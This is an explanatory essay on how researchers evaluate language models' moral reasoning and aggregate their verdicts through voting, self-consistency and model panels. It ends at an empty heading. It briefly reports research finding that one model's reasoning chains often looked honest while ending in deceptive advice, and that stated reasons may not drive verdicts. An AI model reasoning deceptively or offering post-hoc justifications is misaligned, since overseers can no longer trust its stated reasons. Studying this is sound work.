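Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that 75 percent compared verdicts with a reference answer. They argue that because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems, evaluations should instead check whether a model reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike, and makes only understandable mistakes.

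The largest attempt to grade reasoning is MoReBench, a benchmark of 1,000 dilemmas. For *MoReBench* (2025), Chiu and colleagues recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 criteria for what a good analysis should include or avoid. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, and a language model judges whether a response meets it. The score is in effect

100 × (total size of the weights satisfied) / (total size of all weights)

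where a response satisfies a negative criterion by avoiding the fault. Suppose the landlord case had a weight of +3 for noticing that the landlord will rely on the form, +2 for suggesting that the brother explain the arrears himself, and −3 for advising a lie. An answer that noticed the reliance and avoided the lie, but missed the suggestion, would score 6/8, or 75.

Across 14 reasoning models, the thinking text satisfied 81 percent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48 percent of those about logically weighing considerations against each other. Final answers satisfied 85 and 65 percent, respectively. Scores barely correlated with results on mathematics and coding tests, so improvements in those subjects may not carry over to moral reasoning, though 14 models is a small sample.

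How models rank on the benchmark depends on how much one values brevity, so the results don't settle whether longer reasoning is better. Longer text has more chances to mention something on the list, and smaller models often outscored larger ones by writing more. Chiu and colleagues therefore also report a score divided by length. GPT-5's thinking text scores higher than Claude Opus 4.1's without this adjustment (61 to 51) and lower with it (16 to 40).

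In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the benchmark underrates models because they write an essay that is then graded against a checklist. They had models write the checklist instead. Lists from three leading models covered 84 to 89 percent of the human criteria, compared with 68 to 72 percent for the same models' ordinary answers. They also found that 44 percent of the human checklists broke the benchmark's requirement that criteria be general, and that rewriting those checklists raised scores by 18.4 points on average.

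This suggests that models can come up with many considerations that they leave out of an ordinary answer, and longer reasoning could add them. But listing considerations is much easier than weighing them. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered 86 percent of the human criteria, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so this measure is a poor guide to which model would give better advice.

Chiu and colleagues designed the scoring to be neutral about the verdict. When experts wrote strong arguments for opposite actions in 30 cases, the two sides' arguments scored almost the same. This neutrality suits dilemmas on which reasonable people differ, but it also means that a developer can't use a high score to decide which verdict to put in the training data.

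### Switching between ethical frameworks

*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tracks which moral considerations models appeal to as they reason. The study had GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B reason in four steps about 1,200 scenarios from existing benchmarks. The models identified the issue, considered intentions and context, looked at the issue from several perspectives, and reached a judgment. GPT-OSS-120B then divided 100 points for each step among five ethical frameworks: duties, overall consequences, character, principles nobody could reasonably reject, and rules that self-interested people would agree to.

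The leading framework changed in 55 to 58 percent of transitions between consecutive steps, and only 16 to 18 percent of the chains kept the same one throughout. The leading framework typically received about 35 of the 100 points, so a switch may be a small change of emphasis. Human annotators judged 94 percent of the switches they examined logically justified, and they rated chains that switched as coherent as chains that didn't.

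Switching frameworks within a chain of reasoning predicted accuracy only weakly. Chains with no switches matched the benchmark's label 63.8 percent of the time, compared with 61.8 percent for chains that switched at every step. The gap was 6.7 points for GPT-5, but for Llama the chains that switched at every step did better. In a separate experiment, forcing a model to use one framework throughout eliminated the benefit of a structured prompt, so developers have little reason to discard chains merely for mixing frameworks.

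Switching better predicted whether a model would give in to persuasion. The researchers challenged 40 chains with three kinds of argument each, and the model changed its position 88 percent of the time after a chain that switched and 68 percent after a consistent one. The difference came mainly from arguments that recast the case in terms of consequences. With so few chains, and three results from each, the effect is tentative and needs further testing.

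### Whether the stated reasons drive the verdict

A chain of thought does not always cause the verdict that follows it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes earlier evidence that on some tasks a model's answer is fixed before it writes any reasoning. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning was least likely to change the answer when the model already had a strong belief. Neither paper focuses on ethics, but Madur's results fit the pattern, since thinking changed the models' stated framework more often than their verdict in all five cases. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) raises the possibility that language models' high-minded moral language is a style learned in training and may not reflect how they decide.

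The most direct evidence on moral questions comes from an experiment for MoReBench, in which Chiu and colleagues replaced three models' reasoning with arguments written by experts. An argument for the opposite action changed a model's choice 81 to 92 percent of the time, while an argument for the action it had already chosen changed it at most 10 percent of the time. So the content of a model's reasoning can determine its verdict, at least when the reasoning firmly supports one side.

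The chains that models write for themselves often point less clearly to a decision. Yuan and colleagues cut off a Gemma model's reasoning before it revealed a decision and asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict the outcome. Gemini correctly identified about 97 percent of the chains that ended in honest advice but only 53 percent of those that ended in deception. That would be 75 percent accuracy on an evenly split sample, so the chains do carry some information about the decision. But nearly half of the deceptive recommendations followed reasoning that led Gemini to predict honest advice, and many chains read like balanced lists of pros and cons.

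This becomes a practical problem when the reasoning is used as training data, as in deliberative alignment. Snoswell and colleagues propose collecting examples of good moral reasoning, training a verifier to recognize them, and using it to reward models that reason well. A verifier for mathematics can be checked against correct answers. Without such a check, a verifier for ethics could learn to reward thoughtful prose that didn't produce the conclusion, and the student would learn to write that kind of prose. A person reviewing the chains would also struggle to tell whether the reasoning led to the conclusion.

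None of the 69 papers in the survey tested whether a model's justifications produced its verdicts. One way to test this is to change the fact that a reason depends on. Suppose a model tells the sister to write "no" to protect her brother's privacy. If the prompt is changed to say that he is happy for the landlord to know, the model's advice should change. If it still tells her to write "no", privacy wasn't the reason, and training on that reasoning would teach a student model to cite a consideration that had no effect on the verdict.

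## Majority votes over repeated samples from one model

A developer who can't tell whether a model's stated reasons produced its verdict can ignore the reasons and count the verdicts. The model answers the sister's question many times, and the developer keeps the most common advice. The mathematical case for trusting this count comes from an eighteenth-century theorem about juries.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

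In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a group choosing by majority between two options, one of them correct. Every voter has the same probability p of being right, and the votes are independent, so learning that one voter is wrong tells you nothing about the others. For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

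where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k voters are right. If p is above one half, P(n) rises as the group grows and approaches 1. If p is below one half, it falls toward 0.

If 11 voters are each right with probability 0.6, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time, but if that probability is 0.4, the majority is right only about 25 percent of the time. Voting favors whichever answer the voters are more likely to give, so voters who are each wrong 60 percent of the time produce a wrong majority about 75 percent of the time.

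Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, prove the result by adding voters two at a time. Two new votes can change the outcome only when one side leads by a single vote. If the wrong side leads, two right votes rescue the decision, and if the right side leads, two wrong votes spoil it. For n = 2m + 1, the net effect is

P(n + 2) − P(n) = C(n, m) · [p(1 − p)]^(m + 1) · (2p − 1)

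Only the last factor can be negative, so the direction of the change depends only on whether p is above one half. At p = 0.6, rescues are one and a half times as likely as spoiled decisions. The limit follows from the law of large numbers, because the share of right votes settles near p, which is a majority if p is above one half.

The theorem assumes that a correct answer exists independently of the vote, which philosophers dispute for moral questions. It also assumes that voters are independent of each other, which is hard to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that people who never speak to each other can still make correlated errors, for instance because they all heard the same lying witness. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that shared evidence is normal in courtrooms and in many expert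 panels. Samples from one model are a more extreme case, since they share the prompt, the training and every weight.

### A separate probability for each question

Once the model and the prompt are fixed, repeated samples are independent because each one uses fresh randomness. But the probability that a sample gives the right answer differs between questions, so each question i has its own p_i. A vote over more samples only shows more reliably whether p_i is above one half. The accuracy of a single sample is the average of the p_i. The accuracy of a vote over unlimited samples is the share of questions with p_i above one half, plus half the share with p_i exactly one half.

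Majority voting can raise or lower accuracy, as two hypothetical sets of 100 two-answer questions show. Here p_i is the probability that one sample answers question i correctly. In the first set, 70 questions have p_i = 0.8 and 30 have p_i = 0.3. One sample per question gets 56 + 9 = 65 right on average, while a majority vote over unlimited samples gets 70 right. In the second set, 40 questions have p_i = 0.9 and 60 have p_i = 0.45. One sample per question gets 36 + 27 = 63 right on average, but the unlimited vote gets only 40. The table gives the accuracy for several numbers of votes.

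| Set of 100 questions | 1 | 3 | 11 | 101 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 at 0.8, 30 at 0.3 | 65.0% | 69.2% | 71.5% | 70.0% | 70% |
| 40 at 0.9, 60 at 0.45 | 63.0% | 64.4% | 62.0% | 49.4% | 40% |

A developer could not have predicted from the single-sample scores alone, 65 and 63, that voting would raise accuracy on one set and sharply lower it on the other. A small trial can also mislead, since three votes improve both. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, worked out exactly which accuracy curves are possible and showed that accuracy can change direction infinitely often as votes are added. This happens because majority-vote accuracy settles after a few votes on questions where the chance of a correct sample is far from one half, but keeps changing for much longer where that chance is close to one half. In the second set, three votes secure most of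 the gain on the easy questions, while nearly all of the loss on the hard ones comes later.

With more than two possible answers, the right one doesn't need a majority, only more votes than any rival. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) includes a proof of the general result. If the most common answer is ahead of the runner-up by a probability margin γ, and there are A possible answers, then K samples return the most common answer with probability at least

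1 − (A − 1) · e^(−Kγ²/2)

If a model gives one verdict 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent of the time, a majority vote over 200 samples returns the first with at least 98 percent probability. The formula gives the same result whether or not the first verdict is correct.

### Self-consistency

The standard method for voting over a model's samples is self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced for arithmetic and commonsense questions. The model writes many chains of thought with some randomness in the choice of words. The developer extracts the final answer a_i from each, discards the reasoning, and returns the answer a that maximizes

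Σ 1(a_i = a)

which is simply a count of the chains that end in a. With 40 chains, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on grade-school math problems rose from 56.5 percent, for a single chain made of the most probable words, to 74.4 percent. Most of the benefit usually came from the first five or ten chains.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the method works because correct lines of reasoning tend to agree on an answer more than incorrect ones do. This is plausible in arithmetic, where wrong chains may end in different numbers, such as 38, 41 or 57, so a right answer that appears in only 30 percent of chains can still win. If a moral question allows only "permissible" and "wrong", every mistaken chain gives the same answer, and the right verdict needs more than half the votes. PaLM's gain on a set of yes-or-no questions was smaller, from 75.3 to 81.6 percent, though the two sets also differ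 in other ways.

Voting can also hurt accuracy on questions with known answers. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) took 64 samples from each of two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7 percent for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama, because a few large gains outweighed many losses. Voting would help stronger models on more of these questions, but hard moral cases may resemble them more than they resemble school arithmetic.

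The size of the majority is an unreliable guide to whether the majority is right. In the arithmetic tests, Wang and colleagues found that accuracy was higher when more chains agreed, and they proposed using agreement as a measure of confidence. On the science questions, Qwen's most common answer was right only 52.5 percent of the time even where its samples agreed most. For Llama the figure was 28.6 percent, lower than its accuracy where its samples agreed least. So if the answer in 60 of 64 samples is that the sister should call her brother, the model has a firm tendency to give that advice, but someone still has to check whether the advice is good.

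### Counting verdicts, averaging ratings and merging reasons

Self-consistency requires a fixed set of answers to count, but advice is rarely given as a choice from such a set. Someone has to sort responses like "call your brother first" and "leave the box blank and explain" into categories, which itself takes judgment. In a study of blame discussed below, two people who sorted models' free-form advice into five verdicts agreed 66 percent of the time. They agreed 89 percent of the time when they only had to decide whether the advice blamed the narrator.

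Averaging ratings takes their strength into account, which a vote does not. Suppose a model rates writing "no" on the landlord's form ten times, on a scale from −3 (clearly wrong) to +3 (clearly fine). Six of the ratings are +1 and four are −3. A majority vote on whether the rating is positive would favor the lie by six to four, but the average is −0.6, a mild disapproval. Giving strong ratings more influence seems right if a strong rating means that the sample's reasoning includes a serious consideration, but it could equally mean that the reasoning is phrased dramatically. With more samples, the average only approaches the model's own mean rating, so averaging has the same weakness as voting.

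Giving more weight to confident samples doesn't seem to help much. Wang and colleagues weighted each chain by the probability the model assigned to it, adjusted for length, and accuracy on the math problems was 74.1 percent, about the same as with a plain count. Bahuguna measured how strongly Qwen favored its chosen answer over the next best and found no clear difference between right and wrong samples for the same question.

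Another approach is to have the model read all the samples and write one answer that combines their reasons, which can preserve a good idea that came up only once. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) reports that across three models and 150 questions, the majority was right 78.4 percent of the time, while the right answer appeared somewhere among 16 samples 87.7 percent of the time. When the majority was wrong, the right answer was among the samples in 43 percent of cases. A merging step could recover some of these, but only if the model recognizes the better answer. It could also replace a correct majority answer with a persuasive wrong one.

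Merging reasons one point at a time can also produce a verdict that most samples rejected. Suppose the model treats writing "no" as acceptable if and only if the landlord's question is unfair and a false answer would harm nobody. One sample accepts both points and approves the lie. A second accepts only that the question is unfair, and a third accepts only that the lie is harmless, so both reject it. The samples' verdicts are two to one against lying, but each point has a two-to-one majority, and together the points imply that lying is acceptable. Social choice theorists call this the discursive dilemma. A developer who merges reasons therefore has to decide whether to base the conclusion on the combined reasons or on the samples' own verdicts.

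### How much of the inconsistency is random

Voting over repeated samples can only remove the variation that appears when the same prompt is run again. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) examines how much of a model's moral inconsistency is of this kind. It uses 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B chose among five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or there isn't enough information.

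Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rewrote each post in 11 ways. Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail, or added a trivial detail such as the weather. Changes of point of view retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's slang. Persuasive edits added a remark like "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing". Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and judged that all preserved the central conflict.

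On a smaller sample, the researchers kept the story the same and changed the instructions. They asked for the explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions to the system prompt, or gave no instructions and had another model classify the resulting advice. The table shows how often verdicts differed from those in the original setup. The first row shows the share of cases in which three identical runs did not all agree.

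| What changed | Average | Range across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (three identical runs) | 8.3% | 3.9–13.4% |
| Surface details | 7.5% | 7.1–8.2% |
| A persuasive remark | 10.8% | 10.0–12.1% |
| Point of view | 24.3% | 17.2–30.2% |
| Explanation before verdict | 22.8% | 13–30% |
| Instructions in the system prompt | 22.5% | 11–39% |
| No instructions, free-form advice | 55.0% | 47–69% |

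Surface edits had little effect beyond ordinary noise, though GPT-4.1 changed its verdict 7.3 percent of the time after them, compared with 3.9 percent from noise alone. Changing the point of view or the instructions had a much larger effect. When models gave free-form advice, they blamed the narrator in 9.2 percent of responses, down from 38.2 percent in the original setup, and often avoided assigning blame. The exact flip rate for free-form advice depends on how well the classifier sorted the responses, but sorting errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large shift.

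Some flips are not mistakes, because a remark such as "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" adds evidence that might lead a sensible judge to change the verdict. The point-of-view figure also probably overstates the effect of the retelling, since the researchers changed the wording of the instructions and verdict labels to match each version. The study has no correct verdicts to compare against, so it measures only consistency.

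Some of the flips are still hard to defend. In one post, a man questioned whether his anxious girlfriend should drink caffeinated tea, and three of the four models found no one at fault. When the rewrite kept his actions the same but replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him.

The flips were concentrated in cases where blame was unclear. Verdicts that no one was at fault flipped 54 percent of the time across the rewrites, compared with 8.9 percent for verdicts against the other party. Cases where repeated runs disagreed were also more likely to flip when the text changed, so repeated sampling is useful for finding fragile cases, even where the vote shouldn't settle them. Four reasoning models still flipped 19.4 percent of the time when the instructions changed, so longer thinking didn't solve the problem.

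According to *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), much of models' reported sensitivity to wording comes from rigid scoring that marks a correct answer wrong when the model phrases it unexpectedly. This is less of a concern here, because in most of these tests the models picked from a fixed list of verdicts. How much variation comes from chance depends on what one measures. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), repeated sampling accounted for about 11 percent of the variance in the originality of models' ideas but 34 percent of the variance in how many ideas they produced.

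### Sampling across rewordings

Resampling one prompt can't remove sensitivity to wording because every sample sees the same words. Let v be 1 if the model tells the sister to write "no" and 0 otherwise, and let w be the wording of her question. The total variance then splits into two parts, a decomposition that Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, adapted to free-form answers:

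Var(v) = E[Var(v | w)] + Var(E[v | w])

The first part is sampling noise within a wording, and the second is the difference between wordings. Suppose the model advises "no" 90 percent of the time under half of the natural wordings of the question, and 30 percent of the time under the other half. The sampling noise then has a variance of 0.15, and the difference between wordings has a variance of 0.09. If a developer draws 16 samples from one randomly chosen wording, the variance of the share advising "no" is 0.15/16 + 0.09, or about 0.10, and more samples from that wording can't bring it below 0.09. If the developer instead draws one sample from each of 16 wordings, the variance is (0.15 + 0.09)/16, or 0.015, with almost the same amount of computation.

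Cox and colleagues sampled six answers to factual questions, either all from one phrasing or spread across six paraphrases. Using paraphrases made the model's uncertainty a better guide to whether its answer was right, without lowering accuracy. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit when models grade other models' answers. With randomness turned almost off, agreement between repeated runs of one grading prompt was 0.89, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Across five paraphrases of the prompt, average agreement was between 0.26 and 0.39 on subjective or open-ended tasks. A developer who only reruns one prompt would miss this instability. Combining the judgments from several paraphrases made them substantially more stable.

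Varying the prompt doesn't replace sampling different chains of reasoning. In one test by Wang and colleagues, the model LaMDA solved 17.1 percent of the math problems with a single chain. A vote over 40 reorderings of the examples in its prompt, with one chain for each, raised this to 19.2 percent, while a vote over 40 sampled chains raised it to 27.7 percent. Sampling a new chain for each rewording of the prompt would combine both kinds of variation.

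Even then, the vote only gives the model's most common answer across the chosen wordings. In the sister's case the average is 60 percent for "no", so if enough samples are pooled, every user gets advice to lie. With separate votes on each wording, the half of users who happened to phrase the question the other way would have gotten advice to tell the truth.

Pooling verdicts across different instructions is harder to justify than pooling across paraphrases. Assigning blame from a list and giving free-form advice are arguably different tasks, and the average of the verdicts may not be a good answer to either. It would make more sense to use whichever format gives better verdicts, but identifying it requires a standard independent of the vote. Without one, a developer who trains a model on majority verdicts also trains it on whatever bias the chosen format introduced.

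## Votes across different models

Sampling one model more often can't change its most common answer, but another model may have a different one. Suppose 70 percent of M0's answers are that the sister should write "no", compared with 20 percent for each of two models from other companies. A majority vote over three samples from M0 favors the lie 78 percent of the time, while a vote with one sample from each model favors it only 26 percent of the time. A panel of different models can therefore correct a tendency that resampling would reinforce, as long as the other models don't share it, but it can also overrule the only model that was right.

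The result of a vote across models will depend on which models are included, because they judge everyday conflicts differently. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), pairs of models judged whether people describing a dispute had behaved badly. Before any discussion, the GPT model judged that the person had not behaved badly in 79 to 85 percent of cases, compared with about 55 percent for Claude and about 51 percent for Gemini.

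### How many independent votes a panel is worth

If n votes each have variance σ², and any two have correlation r, the variance of their average is

σ² · [1 + (n − 1) r] / n

The average of m independent votes has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of votes:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

Fifteen votes with a correlation of r = 0.5 count as 15/8, or about 1.9, independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation can't raise that number above 1/r, which is 2 here.

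To estimate r, researchers mark each model's answer to each question as right or wrong and correlate the marks for every pair of models. A positive correlation means the two models tend to miss the same questions. Repeated samples from one model are highly correlated because the model keeps missing the same questions. The effective number measures how much separate information the votes contain, but that information can still favor the wrong answer.

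Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation for nine models from seven companies on three test collections. In two of them, the models judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and in the third they choose which of two hypotheses better explains a situation. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen.

| Collection | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best single model |
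|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Kohli estimates that independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94 percent accuracy on MNLI. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9 percent of the time.

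Judges on other panels also make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten model judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product labels for online shops, the errors of judges from the same family had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 across families. The 21 judges amounted to 2.6 effective votes, but the panel still outperformed each judge alone.

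*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with the same developer or architecture agree more often when both are wrong. It also reports that more accurate models have more correlated errors, so using better models may not solve the problem of shared errors.

### Choosing the number of approvals

A developer who uses a panel to screen training data also has to decide how many models must approve an example. Li and Hai (2026) studied this choice in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, using 174,384 votes from 28 models. The models approved or rejected factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers that might repeat a common misconception.

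Their one-factor model gives each voter i a hidden score

Z_i = √ρ · W + √(1 − ρ) · ε_i

W is the same for every voter, ε_i is specific to one voter, and all of them are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. A voter approves if its score falls below a cutoff, which is set to match how often it approves in practice. W stands for anything that sways all the models together, such as a misleading phrase in the item. Adding voters averages out the ε_i but leaves W untouched. If each voter is right with probability p, above one half, the error rate of an unlimited majority is

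Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, the error rate falls from 20 percent for one model to about 14 percent for infinitely many. The value 0.6 is close to the average that Li and Hai found between open models of different families. (A correlation between hidden scores is larger than the correlation r between the resulting votes: for votes equally likely to go either way, ρ = 0.6 corresponds to r = 0.41.) Repeated samples from one model had a median ρ of 1.00, and a majority of three such samples brought almost no improvement.

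The best number of required approvals, k, minimizes the loss

L(k) = P(reject | good) + κ · P(approve | bad)

Here κ is the ratio of bad items to good ones, multiplied by how much worse it is to approve a bad item than to reject a good one. Suppose five independent models screen advice for the training set, each approving good advice 80 percent of the time and bad advice 25 percent of the time. If good and bad advice are equally common and the two mistakes are equally bad, κ is 1 and the developer should require three approvals. If the advice is still equally common but training on bad advice is four times as bad as discarding good advice, κ is 4 and the developer should require four.

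Li and Hai estimated approval rates and correlations on half of their items, used them to pick k, and tested the choice on the other half. The average loss, multiplied by 100, was 60.3 under majority rule and 52.5 when they picked k as if the models were independent. Including the correlations reduced it to 50.8, so most of the benefit came from accounting for how serious each kind of error is. But if models share more errors on bad items than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence that an item is good than a narrower majority. A developer can decide how serious bad moral advice is, but estimating the approval rates requires examples already known to be good or bad.

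### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had checked. The majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of them, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5 percent. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

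At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but if all 15 had guessed at random among the four options, at least one would have been right 98.7 percent of the time. The figure therefore doesn't justify the authors' conclusion that the group collectively "knows" the answer but that voting can't recover it. The best model's lead over the vote is more informative. Correlated errors explain only part of that lead, because a simple vote also gives the weakest model, which scored 57.7 percent, as much influence as the strongest, which scored 90.5 percent.

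The 15 models averaged about 75 percent, so the vote was much better than a typical member. Manrique and colleagues could identify Gemini as the best model because they had an answer key. A developer without one might do better to take a vote than to guess which model is best.

### Agreement on moral verdicts

None of these tasks involves moral judgment, and the evidence on moral verdicts mostly concerns agreement. Madur compared five models with and without thinking on 100 moral cases and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for chance. Without thinking, alpha was 0.78 over all the cases but 0.08 on the 21 where the models disagreed. Part of that drop comes from selecting those cases for their disagreement, but the pattern still limits what a panel can do. On the other 79 cases, any one of the models would have given the panel's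 verdict. On the disputed cases, the models typically split three to two or four to one, so replacing one model could often reverse the outcome.

Models agree even more on familiar dilemmas. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), seven of eight models would divert the trolley and one declined to choose. When pressed, all eight said that Heinz, a man in a well-known psychology example, was justified in stealing a drug.

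These figures can't be used in the formula for effective votes, because r measures shared errors and there is no agreement on which verdicts are errors. A researcher could count verdicts that differ from the human majority's as errors, but this assumes the majority is right.

### Weights and surprisingly popular answers

One way to improve on a simple majority is to give better models more influence. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive the best weights for voters that are independent once the right answer is fixed. With two possible answers, a model that is right with probability x gets the weight

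w = ln[x / (1 − x)]

A model with 90 percent accuracy gets a weight of 2.20 and one with 70 percent accuracy gets 0.85, so the stronger model can outvote two of the weaker ones but not three. Equally accurate models get equal weights. Measuring each model's accuracy to set the weights requires an answer key. Even with a key, weighting doesn't remove errors the models share. When Kohli weighted the nine models using the correct answers, the panel closed at most 11 percent of the gap between its performance and that expected from independent voters.

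The surprisingly popular method, which Prelec and colleagues published in 2017, picks the answer that gets more votes than the voters expected, and it doesn't require an answer key. Suppose six of ten models say the sister may write "no", but the panel's average prediction was that eight would. Telling the truth wins because it got four votes and the panel expected two. The reasoning is that people who know a truth that isn't obvious often realize that most others will miss it, while mistaken people expect to be in the majority. A developer can estimate the models' predictions of each other's votes from how their answers coincided on earlier questions.

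This method works well for some human crowds, but Ai and colleagues found it worse than a simple majority vote for models. They think this is because models' errors are less systematic than people's. In a simulation with four voters and two possible answers, the method was right 79.9 percent of the time, compared with 85.1 percent for the majority. Their "inverse" version compares each answer's votes with the number expected if the other models had answered differently. It was right 90.5 percent of the time in the simulation, about as often as the best single voter.

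On three real datasets, their methods beat majority voting by 0.5 to 1.5 points. Weighting raised accuracy from 17.2 to 24.8 percent on questions where at least two of four strong models had chosen the same wrong answer.

Without an answer key, a developer has to estimate each model's accuracy from the votes. One method from Ai and colleagues treats the panel's combined answers as correct and gives more weight to models that match them. On moral questions, this could reduce the influence of the only model whose answer accounts for a relevant consideration.

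Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, applied a related method to 42,501 summaries of Reddit dilemmas. Each model rated how acceptable an action was from 0 to 1 under five moral theories. An algorithm then alternated between estimating the consensus and estimating how clearly each model separated acceptable from unacceptable actions, and it gave clearer models more weight. When the researchers added a fake model that assigned 0 or 1 at random, a plain average was closer to the fake model's ratings than to any real model's, but the fake model had little effect on the weighted consensus. The researchers say they aim at "coherence over correctness", and if most of the models shared a bias, the method would treat it as reliability.

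### What a moral vote could be evidence of

Jury theorems assume that there is a correct answer, an assumption that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as their central philosophical commitment. The value of a panel's moral verdict depends on what, if anything, would make it correct.

If there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks, a vote can be evidence about them, as several doctors' opinions are evidence about a diagnosis. But it is good evidence only if the voters are usually right about that kind of question. Critics of using Condorcet's jury theorem to defend democracy argue that if legislators were competent and independent enough, legislatures in different countries would reach the same moral conclusions, but they disagree about matters such as euthanasia. Language models agree with each other more than legislatures do, but they learned from much of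 the same text, so they could agree for reasons other than being right.

The encyclopedia also describes a tension between the theorem's two requirements. Votes become independent only after one holds fixed everything that influences all the voters. If those influences are misleading in a particular case, each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. For example, the models' training text might be full of advice to cover for one's family. Given that text, their votes on the sister's question might be independent, but each would lean toward the lie, so adding models would make the wrong verdict more likely.

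If morality is relative to a community, the right verdict is whatever that community's norms require, and the panel's vote is a prediction about those norms. The developer has to decide which community to use, and asking its members would test that prediction more directly than adding models would. If majority opinion makes a verdict right, a good survey can identify the right verdict, and the models can only estimate the survey's result.

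If reasonable people can differ and no answer is best, the theorem doesn't apply. People may still vote in such cases, because a vote gives everyone affected an equal say in a decision they must make together. That reason doesn't apply to a panel of models, because they don't rent or own the flat or represent anyone who does. The panel can still help by identifying cases where the advice should mention more than one defensible view.

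Many hard cases also depend on ordinary facts, and voting is easier to defend for those. For example, there is a correct answer to whether landlords in the sister's city usually reject applicants with old arrears, even if there isn't one to how much her brother's privacy should count.

### When majorities contradict each other

A panel can also vote on general principles before applying them, but the positions that win majorities may be impossible to follow together. In the example below, three models consider what the sister owes the people involved. The form allows only a yes or no answer, with no space for an explanation.

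| Principle | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She should complete the form | Accept | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| She should write nothing false | Accept | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| She should not reveal the arrears | Reject | Accept | Accept | Accept |

Each model is consistent. Model 1 recommends that she answer yes, Model 2 that she answer no, and Model 3 that she decline to be a referee. Yet each principle has a two-to-one majority, and no action satisfies all three principles. Counting the recommended actions can't settle this conflict, because each action has one vote, though it can settle the conflict between reasons and verdicts that can arise when a developer merges samples.

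According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, the formal study of such cases grew out of the "doctrinal paradox", a problem legal scholars noticed in courts where several judges must reach a common verdict and justify it. The paradox can arise with any three or more propositions that can't all be true but would be compatible if any one were dropped.

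One remedy is to require more than a two-thirds majority. A consistent voter accepts at most two of the three principles, so the three can't all have more than two-thirds support. In the example, though, this rule accepts none of them and leaves the sister without advice. Another remedy is to vote on the principles in order and reject any that conflict with those already accepted, but the result depends on the order. The sister reveals the arrears if the panel starts with completing the form and avoiding falsehood, but lies if it starts with completing the form and protecting her brother's privacy. The vote counts don't justify one order over another.

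### What a majority label discards

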